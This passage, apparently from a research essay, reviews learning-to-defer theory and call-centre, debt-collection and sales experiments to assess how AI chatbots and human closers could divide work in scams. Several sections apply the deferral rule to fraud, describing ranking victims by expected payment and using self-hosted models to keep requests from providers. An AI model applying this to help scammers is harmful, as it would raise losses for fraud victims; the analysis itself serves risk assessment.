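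These failures are only weak evidence that getting paid is the hard part. Copying the wrong address is a clerical mistake that a competent criminal could correct in a minute. It shows that nobody had checked the extortion, not that a model can't persuade a victim to pay.

Other criminals have already given part of the closing stage to a chatbot, though people are still involved. Axios' *Ransomware gangs experiment with AI* (2025) reports that a group called Global Group sent its victims to a chatbot that negotiated the ransom, made threats and raised its demands. One demand was worth about $1 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims*, and the group's criminal partners could watch the negotiation and step in. Urosevic's *Cybercriminals turn to AI to negotiate ransomware payments* quotes Paul Caiazzo of the security firm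 Quorum Cyber, whose team often meets a chatbot at the start of such talks.

Unlike Katie when she first invested, a company hit by ransomware knows that it is dealing with criminals and has already lost its files, so the chatbot doesn't have to win its trust. The last part of Katie's case, when the operation demanded a tax and a fee to release her savings, was more like a ransom. A chatbot posing as the platform's customer service could make such demands without imitating Ethan. Operations might therefore automate the demands for final fees before they automate the pitch for the first investment, which would leave a human closer with a shorter task between the automated stages.

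An operator can also design the fraud so that it needs no closer. In the dating-app network, users who used up their message allowance bought more messages with in-app coins, so the software took the payments. The studio still recruited gig workers to make live video calls and follow users back on social media, which Claude couldn't do and which helped convince users that the app was genuine. There was roughly one real person for every three AI personas. The case shows that the human step need not come at the moment of payment, and that a shortage of closers doesn't limit a fraud that collects small sums from many people. But buying coins is a much smaller step than investing one's savings, so the case isn't evidence that a model could have taken $130,000 from Katie.

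Researchers have built agents that carry out whole scams. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes one, ScamAgents, that conducts scam calls over many turns, adapts to the listener's answers and speaks with a synthetic voice. The survey concludes that unconvincing personas, delays in replying and the difficulty of reaching victims still limit such systems. Better models may well remove the first two limits. But a phone scam can be over in one call, so success at phone scams would not show whether a model can choose the right moment after weeks of friendship.

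Even a model that closed as well as a person might not replace closers everywhere. In Mirsky's account, a person takes over partly to keep the request for money away from the model's provider. That reason remains however capable commercial models become, unless the syndicate switches to a model it can download and run on its own computers, where no provider receives the conversation. How long the human step lasts may therefore depend as much on the quality of downloadable models as on that of the best commercial ones.

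## What learning-to-defer theory says about dividing work

How much a few closers can add depends partly on which victims reach them. Closers who saw a random tenth of the victims could add only about a tenth of what they would add by handling everyone. They would add more if the operation could pick out the victims with whom a person makes the most difference. Computer scientists have studied this kind of choice since 1970, and since 2017 many have called it learning to defer. They had lawful work in mind, such as reading X-rays, moderating online posts and catching fraud, but their results apply to any operation with more cases than people.

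### From refusing to answer to passing a case on

In the earliest work, which involved no person, C. K. Chow asked when a pattern-recognition program should refuse to answer. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a penalty of *c*. If the program answers, its average penalty is its chance of being wrong, so it should answer only when that chance is below *c*, which means its chance of being right is above 1 − *c*. The program doesn't need an exact estimate of that chance. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when *c* is 0.2, the program only has to establish that its chance of being right is above 80 per cent, and the decision is the same at 88 per cent as at 96.

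When a model refuses a case, somebody else usually has to decide it, and Chow's rule ignores how good that person is. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) gave the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues therefore proposed learning to defer, which trains the model on the results of the whole system, including the doctor's mistakes. They proved that Chow's approach is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every input.

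### The deferral rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the idea a general form. For any case, let *M* be the expected loss if the model handles it, *H* the expected loss if a person does, and *c* the cost of the person's time. Let *r* be 1 if the system passes the case to the person and 0 if the model keeps it. The system's loss is then the average, over all cases, of

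(1 − *r*) × *M* + *r* × (*H* + *c*).

The same expression can be written as *M* + *r* × (*H* + *c* − *M*). The first term doesn't depend on who gets the case, so the system does best by setting *r* to 1 whenever the bracket is negative. That gives the deferral rule: pass the case on when

*H* + *c* < *M*.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states the rule in terms of fees. Consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss is larger than the expert's fee. If there is no fee and all wrong answers are equally bad, each case goes to whoever is more likely to get it right. The person may have information the model lacks, such as a patient's medical records, which lowers *H*. The system can benefit from this information without seeing it, as long as it can identify the kinds of case the person tends to handle well.

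The rule changes when there are too few people. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that a system with a fixed limit on human capacity should pass on the cases where the model's expected loss exceeds the person's by the most. If the system passed on a case with a small gap and kept one with a larger gap, swapping them would reduce the total loss without taking more human time. The system therefore ranks cases by their gap and passes them on from the top until the people are fully occupied or the remaining gaps are too small to justify a person's time. The fewer people there are, the larger the gap has to be for a case to be passed on.

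### A call centre with too few people

Imagine a call centre that receives 1,000 calls and has enough staff to take 100. The calls are of three types, which the system can tell apart.

| Type of call | Number | Model gets right | Person gets right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| B | 200 | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| C | 100 | 60% | 90% | 30 points |

The model's confidence is lowest on type B calls, so a system that assigned calls by confidence would send 100 of them to the staff. But type B calls are hard for both the staff and the model, and the staff would get only five more of them right than the model would, a smaller improvement than they would make on type C calls.

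| Arrangement | Calls people take | Calls handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 805 |
| People take the model's least certain calls (half of type B) | 100 | 810 |
| People take type C | 100 | 835 |
| People take types B and C | 300 | 845 |
| People take every call | 1,000 | 859 |

Replacing the model with people on every call would produce 54 more correct results. Using a tenth of that human labour on type C would produce 30 of the 54. Giving people the next 200 calls would add 10, and giving them the last 700 would add only 14.

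This depends on the gaps being so unequal. If people were better by the same 5.4 points on every call, a tenth of the labour would bring a tenth of the gain. It also depends on the calls taking equally long. When they don't, the system should rank them by the gap per minute of human time. For example, if a type C call took more than six times as long as a type B call, staff time would be better spent on type B.

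The example also shows why the model's own score is a poor guide to the pipeline's results. Suppose engineers raised the model's accuracy on type C from 60 to 85 per cent. Alone, the model would get 830 calls right instead of 805. But the staff were already handling type C, and their lead over the model there would shrink to 5 points. They could then add only five correct calls wherever they worked, so the pipeline would still get 835 right. If the engineers instead raised accuracy on type A from 95 to 97 per cent, the model would gain only 14 correct calls, but the pipeline would gain 14 as well. Madras and colleagues concluded more generally that developers should train and evaluate the whole pipeline, not only the model.

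### Training the model and the rule

Developers can train the model first and then decide when it should defer, or they can train the model and the deferral rule together. Separate training is simpler, but the model may use some of its limited capacity on cases that people will handle anyway, like type C. Okati and colleagues proved that the best model for full automation is generally not the best one for a pipeline, unless the cases it passes on had no net influence on its training.

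Mozannar and Sontag compared joint training with separate training. In 200 trials with artificial data and very simple models, joint training improved the accuracy of the whole system by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only when they set the model's training to ignore cases that the expert got right. In other settings it did no better than separate training. They also trained an image classifier alongside a simulated expert that classified five of ten categories perfectly and guessed at the rest. With only 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70 per cent accuracy and separate training reached 62 per cent.

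The advantage of joint training shrinks as models become more flexible. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, measured flexibility by VC dimension, roughly the largest number of examples that a type of model can label in every possible way. If the model has VC dimension *d* and the deferral rule has *k*, the worst-case error added by separate training is between 1/(*d* + 1) and *k*/*d*, even with well-chosen types of model. With *d* at 1,000 and *k* at 10, the range is about 0.1 to 1 percentage point. Separate training can also use ordinary data that doesn't include a particular expert's answers.

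Finding the best pair of model and deferral rule can be extremely hard, even when both are simple. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied models and deferral rules that each divide the cases with a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions. They proved that even when some such pair would make no mistakes, no efficient method can be sure of finding a pair that does even slightly better than guessing, unless two classes of problem, NP and RP, are the same. Most computer scientists believe they are different. Without deferral, a perfect dividing line is easy to find if one exists, so the difficulty comes from having to choose both lines at once.

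This wouldn't protect potential victims of fraud much, because it is a worst-case result. Mozannar and colleagues also provide a method that finds the exact optimum for problems of moderate size and a faster one that did well in their experiments. In any case, a criminal group would be more likely to take a general-purpose language model and add a deferral rule afterwards. Charusaie and colleagues' result suggests that little may be lost by adding the rule afterwards when the model is very flexible, but their bound applies to classifiers, and nobody has calculated it for a chatbot trying to win someone's trust.

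Getting the data is a more practical obstacle. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) draws on experience of catching payment fraud at Feedzai, a company that makes software for banks and merchants. Most methods need to know what a person would have decided in every training case, but in the paper's example analysts review only the hardest 5 per cent or so of purchases. An analyst's record on those cases is a poor guide to how they would do on the rest. Joint training also leaves the model unable to handle the cases it has learned to pass on, which is a problem if the analysts are away. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) proposes a method that respects each analyst's workload, but its tests used nine simulated analysts because large records of several people judging the same cases are so rare.

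A language model can also decide when to hand over. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on decisions such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking. They treated the human decision as correct, so Chow's rule was the right one. If a mistake is four times as bad as asking a person, the model should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75 per cent. By default, the models behaved as if they had very different thresholds. GPT-5-mini started to act more often than ask at about 53 per cent accuracy, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so only at 91 per cent. In two-thirds of the conditions, the models overestimated their own accuracy.

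Training corrected most of this. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one small model to compare the two costs step by step, it made the right choice almost every time, even on a type of decision it had not seen in training. But they had given it the accuracy of a simple prediction in each case. Without that figure, its score fell to about 84 per cent because it made one up. A model can easily learn to apply the rule, but it still needs a good estimate of how likely it is to be right. Most of the eight models were small or old, and newer ones may estimate better.

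### Staff who are busy or tired

Until recently, most of the theory treated people as always available and equally good all day. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, added a queue. In their setup, a language model answers questions and can send some of them to experts, who take time to reply. Every question it sends lengthens the wait for later ones, so the decision to defer has to account for that delay as well as the expert's time. The best rule still uses a threshold, but one that depends on how many questions are already waiting. In the call centre, this could mean that the model keeps type B calls during a busy hour and the staff take them during a quiet one.

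Their system also had to learn how reliable the model was while it ran, and it could learn only from the questions it passed to the experts, because nobody checked the model's answers that it accepted. If the model happened to get the first few questions of some type right, the system could judge that type safe, stop sending it to the experts and never discover its mistake. To avoid this, Saketos and colleagues had the system assume the worst about the model until enough expert answers had come back. This uses some expert time early on, but they proved that no method can do much better in the long run.

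People's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83 per cent of patients without cancer early in the morning but 72 per cent by late morning. Mou and colleagues replaced the fixed *H* in the deferral rule with one that changes over time, which they estimated from the person's recent results. Their system made better decisions than the standard method in tests with simulated experts. They copied some of the experts' changes in accuracy from real image labellers.

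When people are much more accurate than the model on a type of call, it can still be best to give them those calls when they are tired. In the call centre, people's accuracy on type C would have to fall from 90 to below 65 per cent before their time was better spent on half of the type B calls, assuming their accuracy on type B did not fall. On type A, a drop of more than two percentage points would make the model the better choice.

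### When to hand over a conversation

Most of this work deals with cases that arrive complete, such as X-rays, but a conversation develops over time, so the system has to decide after every message whether to hand over or wait. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) studied this decision in *Time to Transfer*, using 7,500 customer-service conversations from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Their program used signs such as repetition, difficult wording and the customer's mood to label each message as normal or as one where a person should take over.

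Ordinary accuracy measures count a handover one message too early as a complete mistake, so Liu and colleagues created a score that gives partial credit for near misses. The score can also penalise early and late handovers differently. An early handover spares the customer some frustration but uses scarce staff time, and a late one does the opposite, so the company has to decide which matters more.

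Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, looked at a closely related decision: when a human salesperson should give up on a call. They treated it as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone must choose the best moment to end a process whose future is uncertain. At each moment, the value of the call is the larger of two amounts:

- what the salesperson gets by quitting now;
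- the expected value of the call a moment later, minus the cost of the time in between.

There are far too many possible conversations to solve this by working backwards from the end of the call, so the researchers used past calls with known outcomes to work out when it would have been best to quit. With hindsight, a salesperson should leave a failed call at the first opportunity and usually stay on one that ends in a sale. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to make the same choices from the transcript up to that point. The resulting model, which they call a stopping agent, listens to the call but never speaks to the customer.

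The data were 11,627 calls from a European telecommunications company. On calls held back from training, an agent that could quit after 60 or 90 seconds would have kept 130 of the 132 sales. A version that could also quit after 30 seconds would have cut the time spent on failed calls by 54 per cent, and using that time for new calls would have raised expected sales by up to 37 per cent. These are estimates from recorded calls, and they assume that the company has plenty of other people to ring. The salespeople had tended to wait until the customer said "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"), which rarely happened early in a call.

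At each point in a handoff pipeline, the options are to let the model continue, bring in a person, or drop the case. The same reasoning suggests that handovers should come later when conversation is cheap. A company loses goodwill with every useless reply to a customer waiting for help, but a scam operation pays very little for another day of chatbot small talk and learns more about the victim. Waiting benefits the operation as long as the added trust and information are worth more than the risk that the victim loses interest. A stopping rule could also save closers' time on people who were never going to pay, possibly including the fake victims that researchers use to waste that time.

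The theory usually assumes that a handover doesn't change the case. This is true for an X-ray, since the radiologist sees the same image as the model. In a conversation, however, the person has to continue from whatever the model has already said. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) measured a similar effect when a cheap language model handed an unfinished task to a more expensive one. On a coding task, the cheap model scored 85 by itself and the expensive one 95, while switching halfway scored 94 at about two-thirds of the expensive model's cost. On a data-to-text task, switching early or midway scored about 49 and switching late scored under 46. Quality fell most where the first model's work was already part of the final product.

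Any damage from the handover must be subtracted from the gap. If the handover lowered people's success on type C calls by 10 points, the call centre would get 825 calls right instead of 835, which is still more than with any other use of the staff. The same drop on type B calls would make handing them over worse than leaving them with the model.

### What experiments with people and AI have found

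In theory, a well-chosen division of labour will do at least as well as the model or the person alone if people's time is free and unlimited, because the system can always give every case to the better of the two. However, when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, they found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working separately.

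The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. A likely explanation is that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to trust the AI.

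This is weak evidence against the theory of deferral, because in over 95 per cent of the systems a person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision, whereas in a deferral system the person doesn't choose when to rely on the model. Only three of the experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their combined result was positive, at 0.22, but so uncertain that the true effect could be clearly negative.

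Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As in that review, people and AI together did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The earlier review had found no significant effect of this kind. The new finding comes from an exploratory comparison between studies that differ in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that it doesn't establish a cause.

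Another response is that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the 74 papers in the 2024 review. Most of the studies gave participants no feedback on whether their decisions were right. Those that did had somewhat better results, although the difference was tentative. Closers get this feedback all the time, because they see whether the payment arrives. If learning matters as much as the reanalysis suggests, experienced closers should benefit more from working with a model than the average participant did.

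These averages are also a poor fit for judging a handoff pipeline, because the experiments weren't designed to measure how much a short-staffed operation gets from the people it has. The call centre's best arrangement gets 835 calls right, while people on every call would get 859. By the standard of the 2024 review, the arrangement would count as a failure because it does worse than people alone. But putting people on every call would take ten times as many staff. If the existing staff handled their hundred calls with no model to take the rest, they would get at most 97 right.

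### Whose loss the rule minimises

The deferral rule can minimize anyone's loss, not only a patient's or a customer's. A fraud operation can count any money it fails to take as a loss, and use the same rule to decide which victims to pass to a closer. Madras and colleagues gave the people affected by their system some protection by adding a penalty when it made more mistakes about one group than another. But the designer chooses whether to include such a penalty, and a fraudster has no reason to include one for the victim.

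For a fraudster, the gap is the difference between what a closer could expect to take from a victim and what the model could. If the model can't get anyone to pay, the gap equals what the closer could expect to take, so the operation should rank victims by expected payment. Date Bait's daily reports would have made that ranking easy. If models become able to close some cases themselves, a rich victim who would pay a chatbot no longer needs a closer, and the closers should move to victims who would pay only a person.

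The theory therefore weakens the argument that a shortage of closers limits the harm. An operation with enough closers for a tenth of the victims might still get much more than a tenth of the money, just as the call centre got more than half of the possible gain. How much more depends on how unequal the victims are and how well the operation can tell them apart. People's savings are very unequal, so the effect could be large, and it would add to any gain from the labour a model saves.

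A criminal operation is likely to fall furthest short of the theory in telling victims apart. The textbook system has information on how well the person does on each type of case, but an operation's records of who pays cover only the victims it has already passed to closers. If its rule wrongly rejects a type of victim, nobody asks those victims for money and the mistake stays hidden, which is the same trap that Saketos and colleagues describe. The operation could avoid this by having closers try some unpromising victims, but that would use up the closers' scarce time.

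The deferral rule a fraud operation learns may also go out of date. Leitão and colleagues warn that a bank's own rule stops working well when fraudsters change their methods in response to better detection. A fraud operation's rule should likewise get worse when banks block a payment route or public warnings make a familiar approach suspicious. Closers also tire, leave or get arrested. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in experts' behaviour and availability as outside its analysis. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows the set of experts to change, and its method learned to send images to the simulated experts who knew most about them. This limit therefore comes partly from the older theory and may not last.

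The assumption that a handover leaves the case unchanged fits romance-baiting especially badly, because the victim trusts one particular character. Experiments in call centres have measured how much a switch from machine to human can worsen results in ordinary service. But the deferral rule compares the result after the handover with what the model would have obtained by itself. If the model would have obtained nothing, every payment the victim still makes after the handover is a gain, provided it is worth more than the closer's time.

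## What call centres show about handing a person from machine to human

Two field experiments in call centres measured how results change when a machine handles the first contact before passing people to staff. In one, a telemarketing company nearly doubled its credit card sales after a bot took over the first contact with customers. In the other, a Chinese lender used machine callers for the first few days after a missed payment. It collected slightly less than it would have with people alone, and the difference remained a year later.

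### Selling credit cards

In *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity*, Jia, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran the credit-card experiment with 3,144 prospective customers and 40 sales agents. They randomly assigned each customer to an all-human team or to one that included a bot. In the all-human teams, agents found out who was interested and then tried to sell them a card. In the mixed teams, the bot used a script to find out who was interested and passed only serious prospects to an agent, who tried to make the sale.

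The researchers mainly wanted to know whether this made agents more creative. They measured the share of customers' questions outside the bot's training that agents answered successfully. The Fox School of Business, where Luo works, reports that agents in the mixed teams answered 2.33 times as many such questions and nearly doubled their sales. It attributes the whole increase in sales to the better answers.

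The evidence that the pipeline sold more is stronger than the evidence that the closers became better at closing. The experiment randomly assigned customers to groups but did not randomise the answers they received, and a customer who wants the card is probably easier both to answer and to sell to. The two groups were alike before the first call, but people who get past a bot's screening may differ from people who get past an agent's.

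Some of the gain may simply have come from saving agents' time. Luo, Jia and colleagues interviewed 28 agents afterwards, and report in *From Mundane to Creative* that agents without the bot spent most of their time trying to get through, dealing with hang-ups and having very short conversations. For agents with the bot, nearly all calls were real conversations.

Skilled agents liked the change. They found the work harder, but they had more time for difficult questions, wrote new scripts and wanted the bot to handle more of the calls. Less skilled agents also got serious customers but struggled to persuade them. They felt slower and more nervous, and many didn't want the bot's role expanded. The researchers call this a "double loss" because these agents lacked the skills to begin with and then had a bad experience working with the bot.

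Versions of the study differ on how far the benefit was limited to skilled agents. An earlier one, *AI Assistance, Employee Creativity, and Job Performance*, found that creativity rose only among top employees serving difficult customers, and efficiency only among bottom employees serving easy ones. A later abstract, *Unleashing Employee Creativity*, describes a general rise in creativity that was larger among the highly skilled. The study had only 40 agents, so dividing them by skill and their customers by difficulty leaves few agents in each group. The finding that creativity rose more among skilled agents is therefore more reliable than the exact pattern across groups.

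Studies of AI assistance tend to find the opposite bias. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents who had an AI assistant and found that novices gained most. Those agents handled the whole conversation, with no handoff. The difference makes sense because an assistant can supply some of what an expert knows, whereas a screening bot takes away the easy work and leaves a novice with the hard part.

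If the Myanmar division described earlier moved all its front-stage workers into closing, it would have almost seven new closers for every experienced one. The credit-card results suggest that the new closers would be the worst at exploiting well-prepared victims, at least at first. An operation could try to make up for this by also giving the newcomers a model to assist them, but neither line of research has tested the two uses together.

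### Collecting overdue loans

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied borrowers with overdue payments, who had much less reason to cooperate. The borrowers were customers of a Chinese online lender with around 10 million active users, which had used machine callers since 2018. The machine could understand speech and answered in a voice that borrowers could easily recognise as synthetic. It told the borrower how much was overdue and usually asked for payment within two hours, but would accept payment by the end of the day. It sorted replies into seven categories, such as being unable to pay or claiming to have paid already, and ended the call when a reply fitted none of them. The script was the same however late the payment was.

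Each month the lender took a random tenth of its larger debts from borrowers who had fallen behind for a second time, and split these debts into two equal groups. People called the borrowers in one group from the start. The machine called those in the other group through the fifth day after the due date, and people took over on the sixth. Choi and colleagues then compared how much of the overdue amount each group had paid, giving slightly less weight to later payments.

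Calls began on day 2, and by the end of that day the machine was 9 percentage points behind human callers. By day 5 it had collected roughly 38 per cent of the money, while people had collected 50 per cent, a gap of 12 points. Then people took over, and the gap shrank to 2 points on day 10 and 0.8 on day 30. Nearly a year after the due date it was still 0.7 points, or about 1 per cent of what the always-human group had paid.

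The early machine calls also seem to have affected later payments. Among borrowers called only by people, 60 per cent missed their next monthly payment. The figure was 2.3 percentage points higher among those called first by the machine, and the gap was still 1.3 points at the twelfth payment.

Choi and colleagues checked whether any weak start does lasting damage by looking at two kinds of weak human start. Borrowers whose first call came at a weekend paid 1.5 points less that day but caught up within days. Those who began with an inexperienced caller paid 1.1 points less on the first day and also soon caught up. This suggests that something about the machine was especially harmful. But even the inexperienced callers did far better than the machine, so Choi and colleagues couldn't rule out that a human caller as bad as the machine would have done the same damage.

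A second comparison shows the effect of never handing a debt to a person. The lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with the machine permanently and passed larger ones to people by day 6 at the latest. Borrowers who owed slightly less than 300 yuan were much like those who owed slightly more, so Choi and colleagues could attribute the difference in repayment to the lender's rule. The table gives the shortfall in each comparison, in percentage points of the overdue amount.

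| Days after the due date | Machine first, then people (compared with people throughout) | Machine almost throughout (compared with people from day 6 at the latest) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 360 | 0.7 | about 5 |

The machine also made the first calls to about 80 per cent of borrowers just above the 300-yuan line. The last column is therefore useful for comparing full automation with a handoff pipeline, but poor for comparing machines with people in the first days. For these small debts, bringing people in raised the amount collected by about 9 points after a month and 5 after a year. For the larger debts, starting with a machine eventually reduced the amount collected by less than 1 point. In this company, then, having a person take over affected collections much more than having a person make the first calls.

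Human callers did better partly because they put pressure on people other than the borrower. Borrowers had named "emergency contacts", usually parents and colleagues. On day 10, the share of calls that went to these contacts was 16 percentage points higher just above the 300-yuan line than just below it. But the machine was also well behind on day 2, when neither side called the contacts much.

### Promises made to a machine

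To find out why the machine did worse, Choi and colleagues looked at the first call each borrower answered on day 2. Borrowers were about as likely to hang up within 10 seconds on the machine as on a person, but conversations with the machine were 31 seconds shorter on average, after adjusting for the time of day. About 44 per cent of borrowers promised the machine that they would pay, 21 percentage points fewer than promised a person. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a promise to the machine meant payment that day, while a promise to a person could mean payment the next day.

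Promises made to the machine were also less strongly linked to payment. Borrowers who promised the machine they would pay were 13 percentage points more likely to pay that day than those who spoke to it without promising. With human callers, the difference was 25 points. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep their word to a machine. But borrowers chose whether to promise, so the figures may partly reflect differences between those who promised a machine and those who promised a person.

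*AI in Debt Collection*, by Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026), supports the idea that borrowers find a person harder to face. The researchers had 3,514 people in Europe read a phone conversation about an unpaid bill, with either a human or an AI collector. Readers had an estimated 19 per cent chance of feeling judged by the human collector and 11 per cent by the AI one, but they trusted the information equally. They were also a little more willing to do the human collector a favour in return, such as writing a review. However, participants only read a script and owed nothing, and two of the three researchers work for a debt-collection company.

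The machine did worse partly because it waited longer between calls, which Choi and colleagues estimate explained 1.7 of the 8.8 points it lost on day 2. It may also have been bad at conversation. People's calls varied much more in length than the machine's, which would make sense if people adapted to complicated cases and the machine mostly followed its script.

### Why sales rose and collections fell

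The two companies used their machines for different tasks. The credit-card bot was used to identify people who were interested, and most of those who said no to it would probably have said no to an agent too. The lender's machine had to get borrowers to repay, and it failed with many whom a person could have persuaded. When the machine handled small debts alone, its long-run shortfall was only about 2 points for borrowers with high credit scores, who may mostly have needed a reminder. The shortfall was larger for borrowers with low scores, who probably found it harder to pay.

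The machines also had opposite effects on the cases that reached people. The credit-card bot removed customers who would never buy, so agents received better prospects, while the lender's machine removed borrowers who paid easily, so staff received harder cases. Choi and colleagues observed the lender's effect when it upgraded its software. One improved version collected 3 points more by day 5 than the original. On day 6, staff who took over from it collected about 1.9 points less than staff who took over from the original, and the improved version's remaining advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

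Another difference is what the researchers counted. The lender had enough staff to call everyone in the always-human group, so the headline comparison measures what each borrower paid and leaves out the labour the machine saved. After Choi and colleagues subtracted callers' wages, the long-run loss was no longer statistically significant when they weighted every debt equally, but a small loss remained when they gave larger debts more weight.

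If a company had too few people to call every borrower, many borrowers would get no call without the machine, and compared with no call the machine would look much better. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) gives a similar comparison from online retail, where a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3 per cent compared with no such service. A scam operation short of closers is in much the same position. Losing 1 per cent per victim would matter little if the machine gave its closers several times as many candidates to start with.

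### When customers know it is a machine

An earlier sales experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), varied whether customers knew they were talking to a machine. Bots or workers called more than 6,200 customers with a highly structured offer to renew a loan. Bots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot said it was a bot before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent. By these figures, a bot that identified itself at the start sold somewhat less than an inexperienced worker.

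Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and found it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. The penalty for disclosure was smaller when the bot identified itself later in the conversation and among customers who had used AI before. More than a billion people now use AI, which is a reason to expect the penalty to have shrunk since 2019.

This may explain some of the lender's losses, since its borrowers could hear that the caller was artificial. The lender's upgrades made the machine better at understanding speech, yet Choi and colleagues found no sign that the lasting damage shrank, as one would expect if borrowers resented dealing with a machine at all. But the loan renewal was an attractive offer that customers accepted or declined within about a minute, so we can't assume the 80 per cent figure applies to people under pressure to repay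 a debt.

How customers respond to a human or automated agent also depends on what they have to do next. Adam, Roethke and Benlian (2023), in *Human vs. Automated Sales Agents*, studied sales by email in a field experiment with 325 participants and an online experiment with 408. Customers were more likely to express initial interest to a human agent, who gave them a stronger sense of dealing with somebody. But they were more likely to give their contact details to an automated agent, which they expected to be more useful and less trouble. If this holds more widely, an openly automated front stage is weakest at first contact, where a company most wants to save labour.

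The University of Mississippi's *Artificial Intelligence Agents Are Reshaping Sales at a Growing Pace* (2026) reports research that found AI best suited to finding customers and to managing deals after they close. The middle of a sale, where the two sides build trust and negotiate, still depended heavily on people. A romance-baiting operation would give this middle part to the model. In Gressel's seven-day trial, volunteers who thought the model was a person trusted it more than its human counterpart. Part of the human advantage in building trust may therefore depend on customers knowing whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.

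### Trials with language models

The automated callers in all three telephone experiments predate current language models. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about handovers from a newer system, although that system used text chat instead of voice. In August 2024, the Chinese shopping site Taobao gave 302 randomly chosen customer-service workers a language-model agent that could handle standard problems by itself. Another 345 worked without it. The workers with the agent supervised its chats and took over when necessary, while handling other customers themselves.

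Monitoring software called in a worker when a problem was beyond the AI agent or when the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Workers could also step in unprompted. Wang and colleagues compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled from start to finish.

| Reason for the takeover | Chats | Length | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
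| Problem beyond the agent | 4,879 | 19% longer | no clear change | no clear change |
| Upset customer, flagged by software | 954 | 41% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | 10% longer | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| No takeover | 3,874 | 65% shorter | no clear change | 0.86 lower |

The first row is the most encouraging for anyone designing a handoff pipeline. A handover took extra time, but customers were about as satisfied as if they had spoken to a person all along. In the last row, the agent's chats got poor ratings even when it needed no help and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's style of communication.

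When workers took over a chat after the customer was already upset, they replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and proposed fewer solutions than in other takeovers. Wang and colleagues think that workers had little hope of resolving these chats, and that the software had called them in too late. Workers who stepped in unprompted usually did so earlier and kept up their efforts.

But the damage is probably smaller than the second row suggests. The software picked these customers because they were upset, while most customers in the matching human chats presumably weren't. Some of them would have been hard to please no matter who answered first. Workers also had little financial reason to persist, since the company paid them for each of these chats regardless of quality. A closer whose income depends on the victim's payment would have more reason to persist.

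Even so, the results show a risk that the person will turn against the machine before a late handover, which would otherwise make sense because conversation is cheap. A good deferral rule would have to act on early signs of trouble, like the stopping agent that monitored sales calls for signs of failure.

In the largest recent sales trial, a company tested its own product. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, randomised 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites between May and September 2026. One group could chat with a sales agent that introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. On the 20 sites that also had human staff, 11.26 per cent of visitors who chatted with the agent bought, booked or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20 per cent of those who chatted with a person. A conversation with the agent cost 1.8 per cent as much as one with a person.

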